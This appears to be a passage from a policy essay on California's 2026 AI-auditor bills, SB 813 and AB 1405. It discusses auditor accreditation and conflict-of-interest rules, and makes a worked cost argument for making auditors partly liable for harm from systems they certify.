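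California has chosen to regulate AI auditors rather than protect the companies they audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 (CIO Dive). The first, *SB 813* (full text on GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert AI auditors, called *independent verification organizations*. Auditors may charge the companies they examine, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for removing auditors who mislead it or lose their independence.

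The second bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it would bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and violators could be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general.

No company has to hire a designated auditor, and an audit does not guarantee protection. In a suit over harm from AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge could therefore accept a good audit as evidence of care and discount a poor one. But judges in discrimination cases have often accepted employers' policies without examining them, and an official designation may make a weak audit look more convincing.

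The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The software industry group BSA called it premature because California has no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI. Waiting until audits are compulsory would also have a drawback, since deployers already buy them and can't easily tell which auditors are competent. How much accreditation helps depends on the agency's criteria. If the agency checks only qualifications and conflicts of interest, an accredited auditor could still certify a system without measuring its error rate.

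Auditors would have a reason to measure the harm if they had to pay for some of it. Suppose an auditor had to pay customers 8% of the harm that a certified system caused, in addition to what the company paid, and added the expected cost to its fee. The certificate would cost the company $50,000 without the monitor and $26,000 with it, which would make the monitor worth buying. Any share above 5% would have the same effect, but above 10% the company would do better to buy the monitor and skip the certificate.

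The 8% share is small because the auditor doesn't control the chatbot, and unlimited liability could drive careful auditors away. Even a small share of liability might lead some auditors to certify only that the company has a written policy. To prevent that, lawmakers could have courts give weight only to certificates that state a measured result, such as the percentage of planted errors that the monitor stopped, and make the auditor liable if careless testing made that figure wrong.
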